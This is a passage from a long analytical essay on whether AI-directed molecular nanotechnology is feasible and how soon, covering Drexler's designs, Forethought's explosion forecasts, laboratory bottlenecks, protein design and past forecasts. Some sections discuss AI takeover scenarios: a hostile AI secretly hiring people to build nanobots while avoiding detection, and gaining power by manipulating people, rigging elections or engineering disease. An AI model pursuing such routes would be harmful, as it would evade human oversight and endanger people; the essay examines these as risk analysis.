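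Drexler gave more detail in *MSEP* (2025), which announced a free program for designing and simulating molecular machines. He says that nobody can yet make the dense, precisely patterned structures that the program displays. Protein machines might lead to them by many paths, but nobody has described any of these paths in detail. He compares this to surveying distant mountains without a map of the land nearby. Jones's complaint that Drexler's route lacked a concrete proposal therefore still applies.

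Drexler also expects molecular manufacturing to produce computing devices a million times more energy-efficient than today's, which would speed up AI. That gain is hundreds of times larger than the one calculated earlier for his rod-logic computer, so he must mean a better design.

Some forecasters share Cotra's timeline. *Drexler’s Nanotech Software* (2024), a blog post, reports a prediction market forecast that a molecular assembler would be built about a year after superintelligence.

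### An explosion in software, then in factories

In 2025, the research organisation Forethought published *Three types of intelligence explosion*, in which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development. It could write better AI software, design better chips or produce more chips. They expect AI to automate software development first. Software also has the shortest delays, because each round of improvement requires only training a new model. Chip production would probably come last and have the longest delays, because companies have to build new plants.

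Better software alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion. If not, AI might also need to improve chip technology, and perhaps chip production too. None of these requires molecular manufacturing, although nanofactories could eventually speed up chip production. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and one that involved chip production to spread it more widely.

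Nanotechnology has a larger part in Forethought's account of physical production, *The industrial explosion*. It comes in the last of three stages.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Claimed speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labour | People, following an AI's instructions | Output grows tenfold within a few years |
| Autonomous factories | Robots | Robots and factories double about once a year |
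| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that build to order | Doubling time falls to perhaps a week |

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, also discusses the case for weekly doubling, which rests partly on experience curves. Industries tend to become more efficient by a fixed percentage each time their total output doubles. Suppose ten million robots double in number in a year, and each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. After about 18 doublings, which would take just under five years in all, the doubling time would fall to a week and there would be 2.6 trillion robots. At 100 kilograms each, they would weigh about a quarter as much as everything people have built and not yet thrown away.

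If each doubling took only 10 per cent less time than the one before, it would take 38 doublings and nearly ten years to get the doubling time down to a week. By then the robots would weigh about a fifth as much as the oceans, so they would run out of materials long before that unless they had become much smaller. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to the learning rate, which nobody has measured for robots that build robots.

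Greater intelligence might help less than expected. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot as human engineers do, it could reach a given doubling time with a tenth as many robots, which would save only three or four doublings.

The other support for fast doubling comes from biology. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The industrial explosion* points out that fruit flies can double their mass in one to three days, and suggests that engineered animals would be easier to develop than nanotechnology and nearly as useful. Flies show that complicated things can multiply very quickly, but they eat fruit that plants have already made from air, water and sunlight. A robot factory would have to mine and refine its own materials. Denain and Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, call such comparisons weak evidence by themselves.

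Even on Forethought's account, nanobots would arrive years after AI had taken over most research, and only once ordinary robots had transformed industry. Cotra's timeline of a year or two is too short for that, so an AI could meet it only by building nanobots without transforming industry first.

### Why laboratories might set the pace

In 2023 a computational physicist who simulates nanoscale materials published a detailed reply to Yudkowsky. The physicist wrote that an AI learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but research is much slower. A high-quality quantum simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. In the laboratory, somebody has to order parts, prepare samples, maintain the equipment and work out why the last experiment failed.

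An AI trying to build nanobots in secret could hire people to do the experiments, but the work would go at human speed and somebody might report it. The alternative is a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build first, probably over several years. The physicist concluded that a hostile AI would have better options, and that people would have a good chance of detecting and stopping an attempt to build nanobots. The physicist expected nanofactories to take at least 60 years at the 2023 rate of research, if they ever arrived.

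Moriarty, whose group had tried the diamond experiments, agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. He pointed out that nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. CBN has since built chains of four carbon atoms, but this hardly changes his conclusion.

Defenders of the fast scenario reply that the human rate of research is irrelevant, because the question is what a million cooperating superintelligences could do in a few years, perhaps with a whole country's help and no need to hide. People could do the physical work, following instructions from AIs that never misread a result or forgot a paper. Such a group might build a specialised laboratory in a year or two.

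The two sides disagree less about physics than one might expect. One defender gave superintelligences about a 50 per cent chance of building some kind of powerful nanofactory, but only about a 5 per cent chance of using diamondoid to do it. The physicist gave the diamondoid version a chance of between 0 and 10 per cent, and was more than 95 per cent sure that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible, though perhaps only slightly more impressive.

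Some evidence suggests that machines could not improve much on bacteria, at least in energy efficiency. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England estimated that a gut bacterium copying itself gives off less than six times the minimum heat that thermodynamics allows for something that grows as fast and lasts as long. However, a machine with a different structure would have a different minimum, and energy efficiency is only one measure of performance.

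### How many rounds of experiment?

If an AI did all the thinking instantly, the time it needed to build nanobots would depend on how many rounds of experiments had to be done in sequence and how long each round took.

| Rounds in sequence | One day each | One week each | One month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 weeks | 1 year | 4 years |
| 500 | 16 months | Nearly 10 years | 42 years |
| 5,000 | 14 years | 96 years | More than 400 years |

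Cotra's forecast requires an answer near the top left of the table, while the physicist's doubts imply one further down and to the right. Running a thousand experiments at once would help only if the results made later rounds unnecessary. Better reasoning would also reduce the number of rounds, because the AI would learn more from each result.

But reasoning can't fully replace experimental results. Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to Sherlock Holmes, who works out a whole story from a few clues. A critic answered that weak data usually fit many stories. A superintelligence might list them all and still not know which is true. Published papers on nanoscale effects come from different laboratories with different equipment, and they leave out much of what an engineer would need to know.

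Nobody has a good estimate of the number of rounds. Denain and Ho complain that researchers have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult it would be for AI to develop particular technologies. They want people to choose a specific technology, state how many AIs there are and what equipment they can use, and then estimate how long the work would take. They could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of solar power, which found that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double its solar power in weeks. Nobody has made a similar estimate for a nanofactory.

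### What calculations can settle

The number of rounds depends partly on how many experiments a computer can replace. Quantum mechanics can in principle predict how any group of atoms will behave, but the computing needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations, most commonly density functional theory, in which doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take roughly eight times as long. At that rate, the four-million-atom arm in *Nanosystems* would take about a trillion times as much computing as a 400-atom piece of it. A more accurate method, often called the gold standard of quantum chemistry, takes about 128 times as long for each doubling, so chemists normally use it only for small molecules.

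Density functional theory's estimates of a reaction's energy barrier are often off by 0.1 or 0.2 electronvolts. That is a small fraction of the strength of a bond, but reaction rates depend exponentially on the barrier. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the predicted rate about 50-fold, and an error of 0.2 changes it about 2,000-fold.

CBN's carbon placements were a close case of this kind. The calculated bond strengths differed by only 0.06 electronvolts and slightly favoured failure, yet most of the placements worked. Comparing bond strengths ignores how the tool pulls, so a better simulation might have predicted this, but the researchers learned it by experiment.

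Calculations are much better at ruling designs out than at confirming that they will work. If a simulated gear collapses, or a reaction would need several electronvolts that the machine can't supply, the calculation is unlikely to be wrong by enough for the design to work. An AI could reject millions of bad designs this way and send only the most promising to the laboratory. It could also favour reactions with a wide margin between the right outcome and the wrong ones, so that small errors in the calculations would not matter.

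AI is making the calculations faster. In 2025 a team led by Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released more than 100 million quantum calculations on groups of up to 350 atoms. Programs trained on such data can predict the forces on atoms about 10,000 times faster than the quantum calculations can. They could make it practical to simulate a whole mechanism on a mounting that shakes with heat, as Jones asked. However, they reproduce errors in their training data and are less reliable for structures unlike those in the data.

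Rare failures are harder to simulate. A simulation usually advances about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step. A machine that performed a million operations a second and failed once in a million operations would fail about once a second, so the simulation would need about 10¹⁵ steps to show a single failure. Chemists have shortcuts for simulating rare events, but the shortcuts work best when chemists already know which event to look for.

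Calculations cannot show what is actually in the apparatus. Moriarty's work on diamond stalled because of damaged tips and poor images, neither of which the simulations of placement tools had predicted. Drexler warns in his announcement of *MSEP* that beginners can easily build structures that "silently violate the conditions for model validity". An expert AI would make that mistake less often, but it would still need measurements to discover that a sample was contaminated or that a tip had changed shape.

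### Protein design as a test

Protein design is the best test so far of how much laboratory work AI can replace, because researchers have designed proteins by computer for decades and routinely check the results. Their success rates have risen greatly.

| Project | What AI designed | Physical trials | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion, University of Washington (2023) | Proteins that stick to a chosen target | About 95 for each of five targets | 19% overall |
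| BindCraft, Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (2025) | Proteins that stick to a chosen target | Small batches for each of 12 targets | 10 to 100%, with an average of 46% |
| Chai-2, Chai Discovery (2025) | Antibodies | At most 20 for each of 52 targets | 16% overall, with a success for half the targets |
| Baker's group (2025) | Enzymes that cut a type of chemical bond | More than 300, over several rounds | A few efficient enzymes |
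| Arc Institute and Stanford University (2025) | Complete genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria | About 300 | 16, or about 5% |

Before these methods, researchers often had to screen thousands of designs, or far more, to find one that stuck to its target. Now they sometimes need to test only 20. For this kind of problem, the optimists are right that better design can replace most of the physical trials. But the success rate falls as the task gets harder. Cutting a bond, for example, is harder than sticking to a target because it requires several groups of atoms to be in exactly the right places as the reaction proceeds.

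Of these, the virus is the closest to a self-copying machine designed by AI. But the AI used a natural virus as its template, and the bacterium that the virus infects does all the copying.

The success also rests on earlier laboratory work. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026), AI could learn to estimate protein shapes only because researchers had spent decades measuring them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting these shapes, learned from about 170,000 measured structures. A molecular machine also has to move, and the review adds that models of how proteins move may need a lot more data.

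Mechanosynthesis has nothing comparable. CBN's published results, listed earlier, total about 740 attempts at seven operations. An AI also has millions of working natural proteins to imitate, but no natural diamond gears. It could generate training data by simulation, which might work better for stiff, regular structures than for floppy proteins, but the data would still contain the simulation method's errors.

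Drexler's route benefits most from this because it begins with proteins. AI has made that first step much easier, but the later steps move towards stiffer materials, which are less like those in the data that made this progress possible.

Automated laboratories could supply the missing data, but the work might still be slow. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the AI model GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory to find cheaper ways of making a protein without living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost by 40 per cent compared with the previous best. The first three rounds took about two months, or roughly three weeks each. At that speed, 500 rounds would take nearly 30 years. The robots also worked with standard plates and liquids, which machines already handle well, while scanning probe microscopes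 in vacuum chambers close to absolute zero are much harder to run in large numbers.

Checking experimental results can be as hard as producing them. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the data and argued that none of the materials was new, partly because the laboratory's software had misread the measurements. A more capable AI might avoid that error, but only with good instruments.

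On this evidence, a very capable AI would probably build molecular machines much sooner than people would, and would probably start with something closer to proteins than to diamond. A year or two seems too short for this, unless surprisingly few experiments have to be done one after another. A decade or two seems much easier to defend, though the evidence doesn't rule out a faster or a far slower arrival.

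### Does the case for AI risk need nanobots?

People worried about dangerous AI have argued for years about whether to mention nanobots at all. *For FAI* (FAI means "friendly AI"), a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong by a writer with some experience in materials science, raised the question. An AI takeover using nanobots can't be more probable than an AI takeover by any means, but the extra detail can make the story sound more plausible. The writer thought it made the story less plausible to scientists, who might dismiss the whole subject as science fiction if the step from smart computer to nanobots came too early. An AI could gain power in more familiar ways, such as by manipulating people or rigging elections.

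Several people agreed. One replied that nanotechnology was only one example among a dozen, and that an AI would probably succeed with at least one of them. If an AI had ten independent ways to take control, each with a 20 per cent chance of working, its overall chance would be 89 per cent, and removing nanobots from the ten would lower it only to 87 per cent. But the ways may not be independent. If several needed slow laboratory work or the help of many people, one obstacle could block them all.

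More recent writing tends to treat nanobots and AI takeover separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought paper, lists nanotechnology, bioweapons and drone swarms as destructive technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring, and treats AI takeover as a different danger. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, the AI in the fictional scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book kills people with an engineered cancer. To do without people altogether, an AI would also need some way to run power stations and make chips, such as nanofactories or large numbers of ordinary robots.

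Drexler himself plays down the importance of nanotechnology, writing in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary", because advances in robotics and automated research lead in the same direction. Unlike Yudkowsky, he argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity", and that people could steer even superintelligent systems through structured tasks without creating an agent with its own plans. If he is right, a very capable AI might build nanobots only because somebody asked it to.

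Yudkowsky's choice of words has not helped his case. He called his machines "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase he seems to have coined in 2021, so readers who looked it up found almost nothing except his own remarks. He later switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria because people kept objecting that nobody knew how to assemble diamond, but critics pointed out that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds too. He presumably meant machines that use strong bonds where cells rely on weak ones, which is a reasonable idea but hard to recognise from either name.

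Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, wrote in The Guardian that Yudkowsky had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Yudkowsky used those words in 1999 to guess when molecular nanotechnology would arrive, not when it would kill everyone. In the same passage, he cited Drexler's rough estimate of 2015. Both dates passed without the technology arriving, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates for nanotechnology, including those that now depend on AI. The missed dates are much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would be dangerous, since an AI could do great harm with technology that already exists.

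## How much weight should a possible but unproven scenario get?

Nobody has proved that nanobots are impossible or come close to building one. People disagree about whether to plan for them anyway. Some think a sound calculation is reason enough to start. Others think planning makes nanobots seem more credible than the evidence justifies.

### Designing what nobody can build yet

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. He starts from well-tested physical laws and known properties of materials and asks what machines they allow, whether or not anyone has the tools to make them. By picking the designs that are easiest to analyse and leaving wide margins for error, he hopes to establish a minimum for what later engineers could achieve.

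Drexler's favourite comparison is with spaceflight. In a 2009 passage reproduced in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he notes that engineers in the early twentieth century couldn't build large aerospace vehicles. But they understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, so those who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

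The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the key equation in 1903:

v = u ln(M/m)

Here v is the speed the rocket gains, u the speed of its exhaust, M its mass with fuel and m its mass once the fuel has gone. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. Burning kerosene with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 3.3 kilometres per second, so a single-stage rocket needs an M/m of about 17, which means 94 per cent of its mass must be fuel and oxygen. If two stages each provide half the speed, each needs a ratio of only about 4, which leaves almost a quarter of the mass for everything else. That design is demanding but clearly not absurd, and an engineer could have worked this out decades before the first satellite.

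That satellite flew in 1957, 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper. *Nanosystems* will not be 54 years old until 2046, so the absence of nanofactories today is weak evidence against the method.

Critics ask why anyone should design a machine that nobody can build. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* replies that the question assumes technology arrives on a fixed schedule, whatever people want or try to do. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay on this kind of design, compares the method with theoretical computer science, which works out what is easy, hard or impossible for any computer and leaves building them to others. It also dismisses hopes of near-term diamondoid assemblers as "false optimism", so accepting the method doesn't require accepting the timetables.

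Drexler often says this himself. The abstract of his 2013 Oxford Martin School lecture, *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology*, promises answers only to a "limited yet illuminating" range of questions. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions*, the time needed to reach these technologies "is unknown".

But he has also proposed a law that goes further: "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law" (Edge, *Drexler's Law*). This is a forecast about what people will do, and we can't derive it from physics. Airliners are a counterexample. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and today's airliners fly at less than half its speed because few people would pay for more.

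### Why an unrefuted sketch is weak evidence

The rocket engineers could measure the numbers that mattered most, such as exhaust speed and the strength of aluminium, but the designer of a nanofactory needs error rates for untried reactions and the shapes of surfaces that nobody has made. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on Soft Machines, Jones wrote that *Nanosystems* is careful, has no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it and does not obviously break physical law, though he still found serious difficulties with it.

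The comparison with spaceflight is also selective, because spaceflight was one of the successes. Early in his career, Drexler was part of the circle around Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who used similar reasoning to design enormous space colonies. In 1974 O'Neill estimated that the first colony, for about 10,000 people, could be ready as early as 1988. His colonies may well be physically possible, but nobody has built one. Exploratory engineering suggested that both satellites and space colonies were possible, but it gave no way to predict which would be built.

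Defenders often add that nobody has refuted *Nanosystems*. How much this supports the design depends on how hard people have tried to refute it. Suppose someone initially gives the design a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If critics had a 90 per cent chance of exposing a fatal flaw if one existed, their failure to do so should raise that estimate to 91 per cent. If they had only a 30 per cent chance, it should rise to 59 per cent.

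The lower figure seems closer to the truth. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reported that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well and that nobody had formally published a comprehensive critique of it. An incomplete design is also harder to refute than a complete one, because critics can't show that an atom in Drexler's positioning arm is misplaced if he never specified its position.

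### Nordmann's "if and then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) objected that people discussing such machines begin with a conditional, "if this technology becomes possible", and go on to a consequence that seems to demand action now. They end up treating the condition as met, although nobody has shown that it is.

One of his examples concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever halt ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Some enthusiasts turn this into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder. Another example is closer to nanobots. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small advocacy group, held that if molecular manufacturing might arrive within 20 to 50 years, people needed to prepare for global abundance and a new kind of economy.

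Opponents of a technology can make a speculative scenario seem likely as easily as its supporters can. A philosopher who writes a long argument against immortality has accepted that immortality is a live issue, and readers may reasonably conclude that experts expect it. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first asked whether the trend was real and then what might slow it, rather than starting with the ethics of life underwater.

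Nordmann is also suspicious of growth curves. The draft minutes of one workshop recorded that brain interfaces for paralysed people had improved from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and suggested that at a similar rate they might match natural speech by 2020. Taken literally, a 20-fold gain every four years would have meant over a million bits a minute by then, far more than speech needs. Progress was slower but still impressive. In 2023 two Californian teams decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, less than half the usual speed of conversation. Nordmann was right to distrust the curve, but anyone who ignored the field because of it would have missed important progress.

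Nordmann's treatment of AI shows the same weakness more clearly. He criticised Bostrom for writing that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann took this to mean that anything not known to be impossible deserves serious attention, which would be a bad rule. But Bostrom's conclusion has held up well. People who took human-level AI seriously in 2007 had nearly twenty years to think about problems that governments now face. A scenario can still happen even if Nordmann's test correctly identifies the argument for it as bad.

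Grunwald, who studies how to assess new technologies, suggests a compromise in which speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He would not call the result applied ethics, because it can't yet guide a decision. His compromise seems about right for nanobots, and it would have allowed the early work on AI to go ahead.

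### How promises lose their hedges

Jones applied the same criticism to his own profession in *The Economy of Promises*, a 2008 essay reproduced on Soft Machines. A laboratory publishes a solid but modest result. The university's press office removes the caveats and adds that the work "could" transform medicine, and by the time the story reaches a newspaper, this vague possibility sounds almost certain. Journalists then look for experts who communicate well and are willing to predict dramatic outcomes, but those experts are often not the people who know most.

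He found a similar process in grant applications. Funding agencies want research with economic benefits, so scientists promise benefits they privately doubt. They can justify this to themselves because science as a whole does produce such benefits, even if most individual promises aren't fulfilled.

His leading example, which didn't involve nanobots, was the US National Cancer Institute's nanotechnology plan. The institute introduced it with the goal of "eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015", a year in which nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer. The plan didn't claim that nanotechnology would achieve that goal, but a careless reader could easily think so.

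Jones's account helps explain why the public takes bold forecasts seriously, but it also applies to successful research, since press releases about messenger RNA used the word "could" too.

### A small chance of an enormous outcome

Proponents have a good answer to the charge of wasting attention. If people wait until a dangerous technology exists, it may be too late to control it, and even a small chance of human extinction matters a great deal. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) give a version of this argument in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, although they think the literature dwells far too much on extreme scenarios.

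A small chance of a very large loss can justify research to reduce it, but that depends on how small the chance is. A one in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. If a research programme could cut that risk by 1%, it would save 80,000 lives on average, which would easily justify a few salaries. If the chance is one in a billion, the same programme would save less than a tenth of a life. Anyone weighing the scenario therefore still has to estimate its probability, which doesn't rise with the number of people it would kill.

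The research also has to have a practical effect. Shvydun and his co-authors complain that speculative work has had very little effect on real laboratories because the field developed in a different direction than the speculation assumed. Such work could even do harm if talk of powerful weapons encouraged a government to build them.

### Multiplying the steps

A scenario that depends on many conditions is less likely than any one of them, and people tend to underestimate how quickly the odds fall as conditions are added. The opening section sets out four steps from nanobots to an intelligence explosion, or five if physics allowing the machines and somebody finding a way to build them count as separate steps.

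| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 3% |

Someone who gives every step an 80 per cent chance should therefore still conclude that the whole scenario probably won't happen. If each step has only a 50 per cent chance, the scenario is very unlikely.

The probability of each step must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and molecular machinery is equally likely to be generally easy, giving each step a 95 per cent chance of success, or generally hard, giving each a 5 per cent chance. Each step considered separately has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the five gives 3 per cent. The correct answer is 39 per cent, because success at one step is strong evidence that the machinery is easy and the rest will succeed too.

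A critic can also make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With a 50 per cent chance at each stage, Trump's overall chance was about 2 per cent, but he won the nomination.

The opposite mistake is to consider only one route to rapid change. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a forum essay, extends the previous section's point about fast-breeding flies by suggesting that an AI might grow what it needed instead of building it from diamond. On this view, proving Drexler wrong would give people little comfort about AI. It would still matter to the question of whether nanobots will start a singularity. Each alternative route makes rapid change more likely but makes nanobots less likely to be the cause.

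### Estimates people have actually given

Open Philanthropy's review gives no probability. Its investigators found no scientific consensus and did not try to judge the technical arguments. They relied heavily on interviews with five people, who generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version able to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Jones, Moriarty and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer. The review discloses that its main investigator had worked with Drexler and that it concentrates on Drexler's perspective.

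The most detailed numbers come from Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good). Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate, had spent the equivalent of about nine months on the subject. He distinguished several technologies that people often treat as one.

| Technology or event | Snodin's estimate |
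|---|---|
| Complex systems of stiff molecular machines working in a vacuum are feasible | 50% |
| They can also make high-performance goods for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and their own weight in goods within three days | 5–25% |
| Some technology at least this capable is feasible, whatever its design | 20–70% |
| Such a technology arrives by 2040 | 4–5% |
| It arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first | 1–2% |

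By "transformative AI" he means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. His median date for it, assuming it is feasible at all, is 2110. He also guessed that researchers had come about a tenth of the way in 35 years. At that pace the remainder would take 315 years, so reaching it by 2110 would require considerable acceleration. He notes that in 2013 Hanson guessed 100 to 300 years for something similar.

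Most of the 4 to 5 per cent comes from multiplying three of Snodin's estimates: a 16 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50 per cent chance that the technology is feasible, and a 40 per cent chance that AI would then deliver it before 2040. The product is about 3 per cent.

The 16 per cent now looks low. If it were, for illustration, 60 per cent and the other estimates stayed the same, the chain would give 12 per cent. The 40 per cent might also have to rise, because AI that arrived earlier would have more time before 2040. But most of the increase would go to scenarios in which AI comes first, and in those nanobots can't set off the intelligence explosion. The relevant estimate for nanobots setting it off is the 1 to 2 per cent, and they would still have to produce runaway intelligence after they arrived.

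Snodin calls his numbers "very made up and not stable", and they deserve no more confidence than that. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, by 80,000 Hours, repeats his 4 to 5 per cent figure and is not a second estimate. 80,000 Hours rates work on the problem as "sometimes recommended", and Snodin wanted two or three people to spend at least half their time on it within three years. Nordmann's worry about wasting scarce attention applies little to so small a request, and much more to press coverage that promises nanobots within the decade.

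More recent forecasts differ partly because they are about different things. The 2024 prediction market from the previous section put a molecular assembler about a year after superintelligence, whenever that comes. Shvydun and colleagues extrapolate from present techniques and expect developments such as DNA structures that deliver drugs and more precisely made parts for quantum computers over the next few decades. They claim "reasonably high certainty" for this approach, which is too confident given how badly extrapolation can go wrong, but their forecasts at least start from devices that exist.

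### How earlier forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Drexler, in the 1990s: molecular nanotechnology around 2015 | Did not happen |
| Joy, 2000: assemblers "quite likely" by 2020 | Did not happen |
| Moriarty, 2004: the most basic reaction for building diamond is nearly impossible in practice | Chemists have done similar reactions on silicon, though not on diamond |
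| Kurzweil, 2005: nanotechnology that can manufacture almost any product in the 2020s | No sign of it, with just over three years left |
| Drexler and Phoenix, 2015: possible within a decade, with money and agreement | Did not happen, but the conditions were not fully met |

The enthusiasts' dates have all been too early, and the Nanofactory Collaboration's timetable has also slipped. This sample is biased because nobody can yet check forecasts for later dates, such as 2110, so it is weak evidence about whether the technology will eventually arrive.

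Kurzweil's forecast is the most revealing of these because it was so broad. He expected people to be able to make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and a data file. A narrow success, such as a molecular factory that made only computer memory, would have fallen short of that forecast, and nobody has achieved even that.

Conditional forecasts are harder to judge. J. Storrs Hall, an ally of Drexler, has suggested that a billion dollars a year for a decade would have been enough. In his Soft Machines review of Becker's book, Jones answers that if this were true, some country in Europe or the Far East, where American academic politics has no power, would have spent the money by now. His argument is reasonable, but it is mostly evidence of what scientific advisers believed. Governments everywhere listen to similar experts, who could all have made the same mistake.

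### Does wanting it to be true make it false?

Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) attributes the appeal of these scenarios to people's motives. He describes an "ideology of technological salvation", in which every human problem is a technical one, the solutions will make somebody rich, and technology will let people escape ageing and death. He traces this ideology to a fear of dying. Jones agrees, and writes that there has been "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's kind of nanotechnology since 2005. Chemists have now joined a few carbon atoms in planned positions, which makes that assessment only slightly too harsh.

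In 2008, Jones argued with several transhumanists (people who want to overcome human limits through technology) about the religious parallel in the comments on Soft Machines' *Coming soon (or not)*. He quoted a passage in which Kurzweil writes that evolution moves towards the qualities people attribute to God and calls freeing human thought from biology "an essentially spiritual undertaking". Michael Anissimov, a director of the World Transhumanist Association, replied that he and most people who expected a singularity rejected that part. Another commenter pointed out that religions have imagined so many escapes from human limits that any technology offering one will resemble some religious idea.

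The commenter is right that a resemblance proves nothing. People longed to fly and told stories about it for thousands of years, and the Wright brothers still managed it. Whether the surface of a tiny diamond gear rearranges itself depends on its atoms, not on what anyone wishes. If motives refuted beliefs, the critics would be wrong too. Smalley was a leading advocate of the government's nanotechnology programme, which Drexler's more alarming ideas threatened to embarrass, and Jones has spent much of his career on the soft alternative.

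Motives matter more when a claim rests on somebody's judgement and outsiders can't check it. Jones's best point is that these technologies always seem to be due within the lifetime of the audience, particularly when it includes possible donors, which he finds suggestive. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of dated predictions of human-level AI and found no clear tendency for people to place it just before their own expected deaths. Many instead placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. Nanotechnology may be different, but for AI, a habit of picking comfortably distant dates explains the predictions better than fear of death does.

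### Possible, but not soon

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a position between the two camps in a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that a singularity is compatible with the known laws of physics and might happen if humanity lasts long enough. But he wasn't convinced that it would come by 2045, or even by 2300. In his view, progress in transport and energy had slowed, and large numbers of people still died from problems that others already knew how to solve. He thought the possibility of nanobots in a century was no reason to neglect poverty, disease or the climate.

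He also doubted that future minds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, because any computer above a fairly low threshold can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. A mind that ran ten thousand times faster than ours would be formidable, but people might still follow its reasoning if they could replay it slowly enough. This argument is weaker than it looks, since replaying a year of that mind's thought at our speed would take ten thousand years.

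In 2022 Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Machine intelligence had come much closer in the fourteen years since his post, but there had been little progress toward the nanobots on his list. Anyone who had used a single probability to cover both in 2008 would have been badly wrong about one of them.
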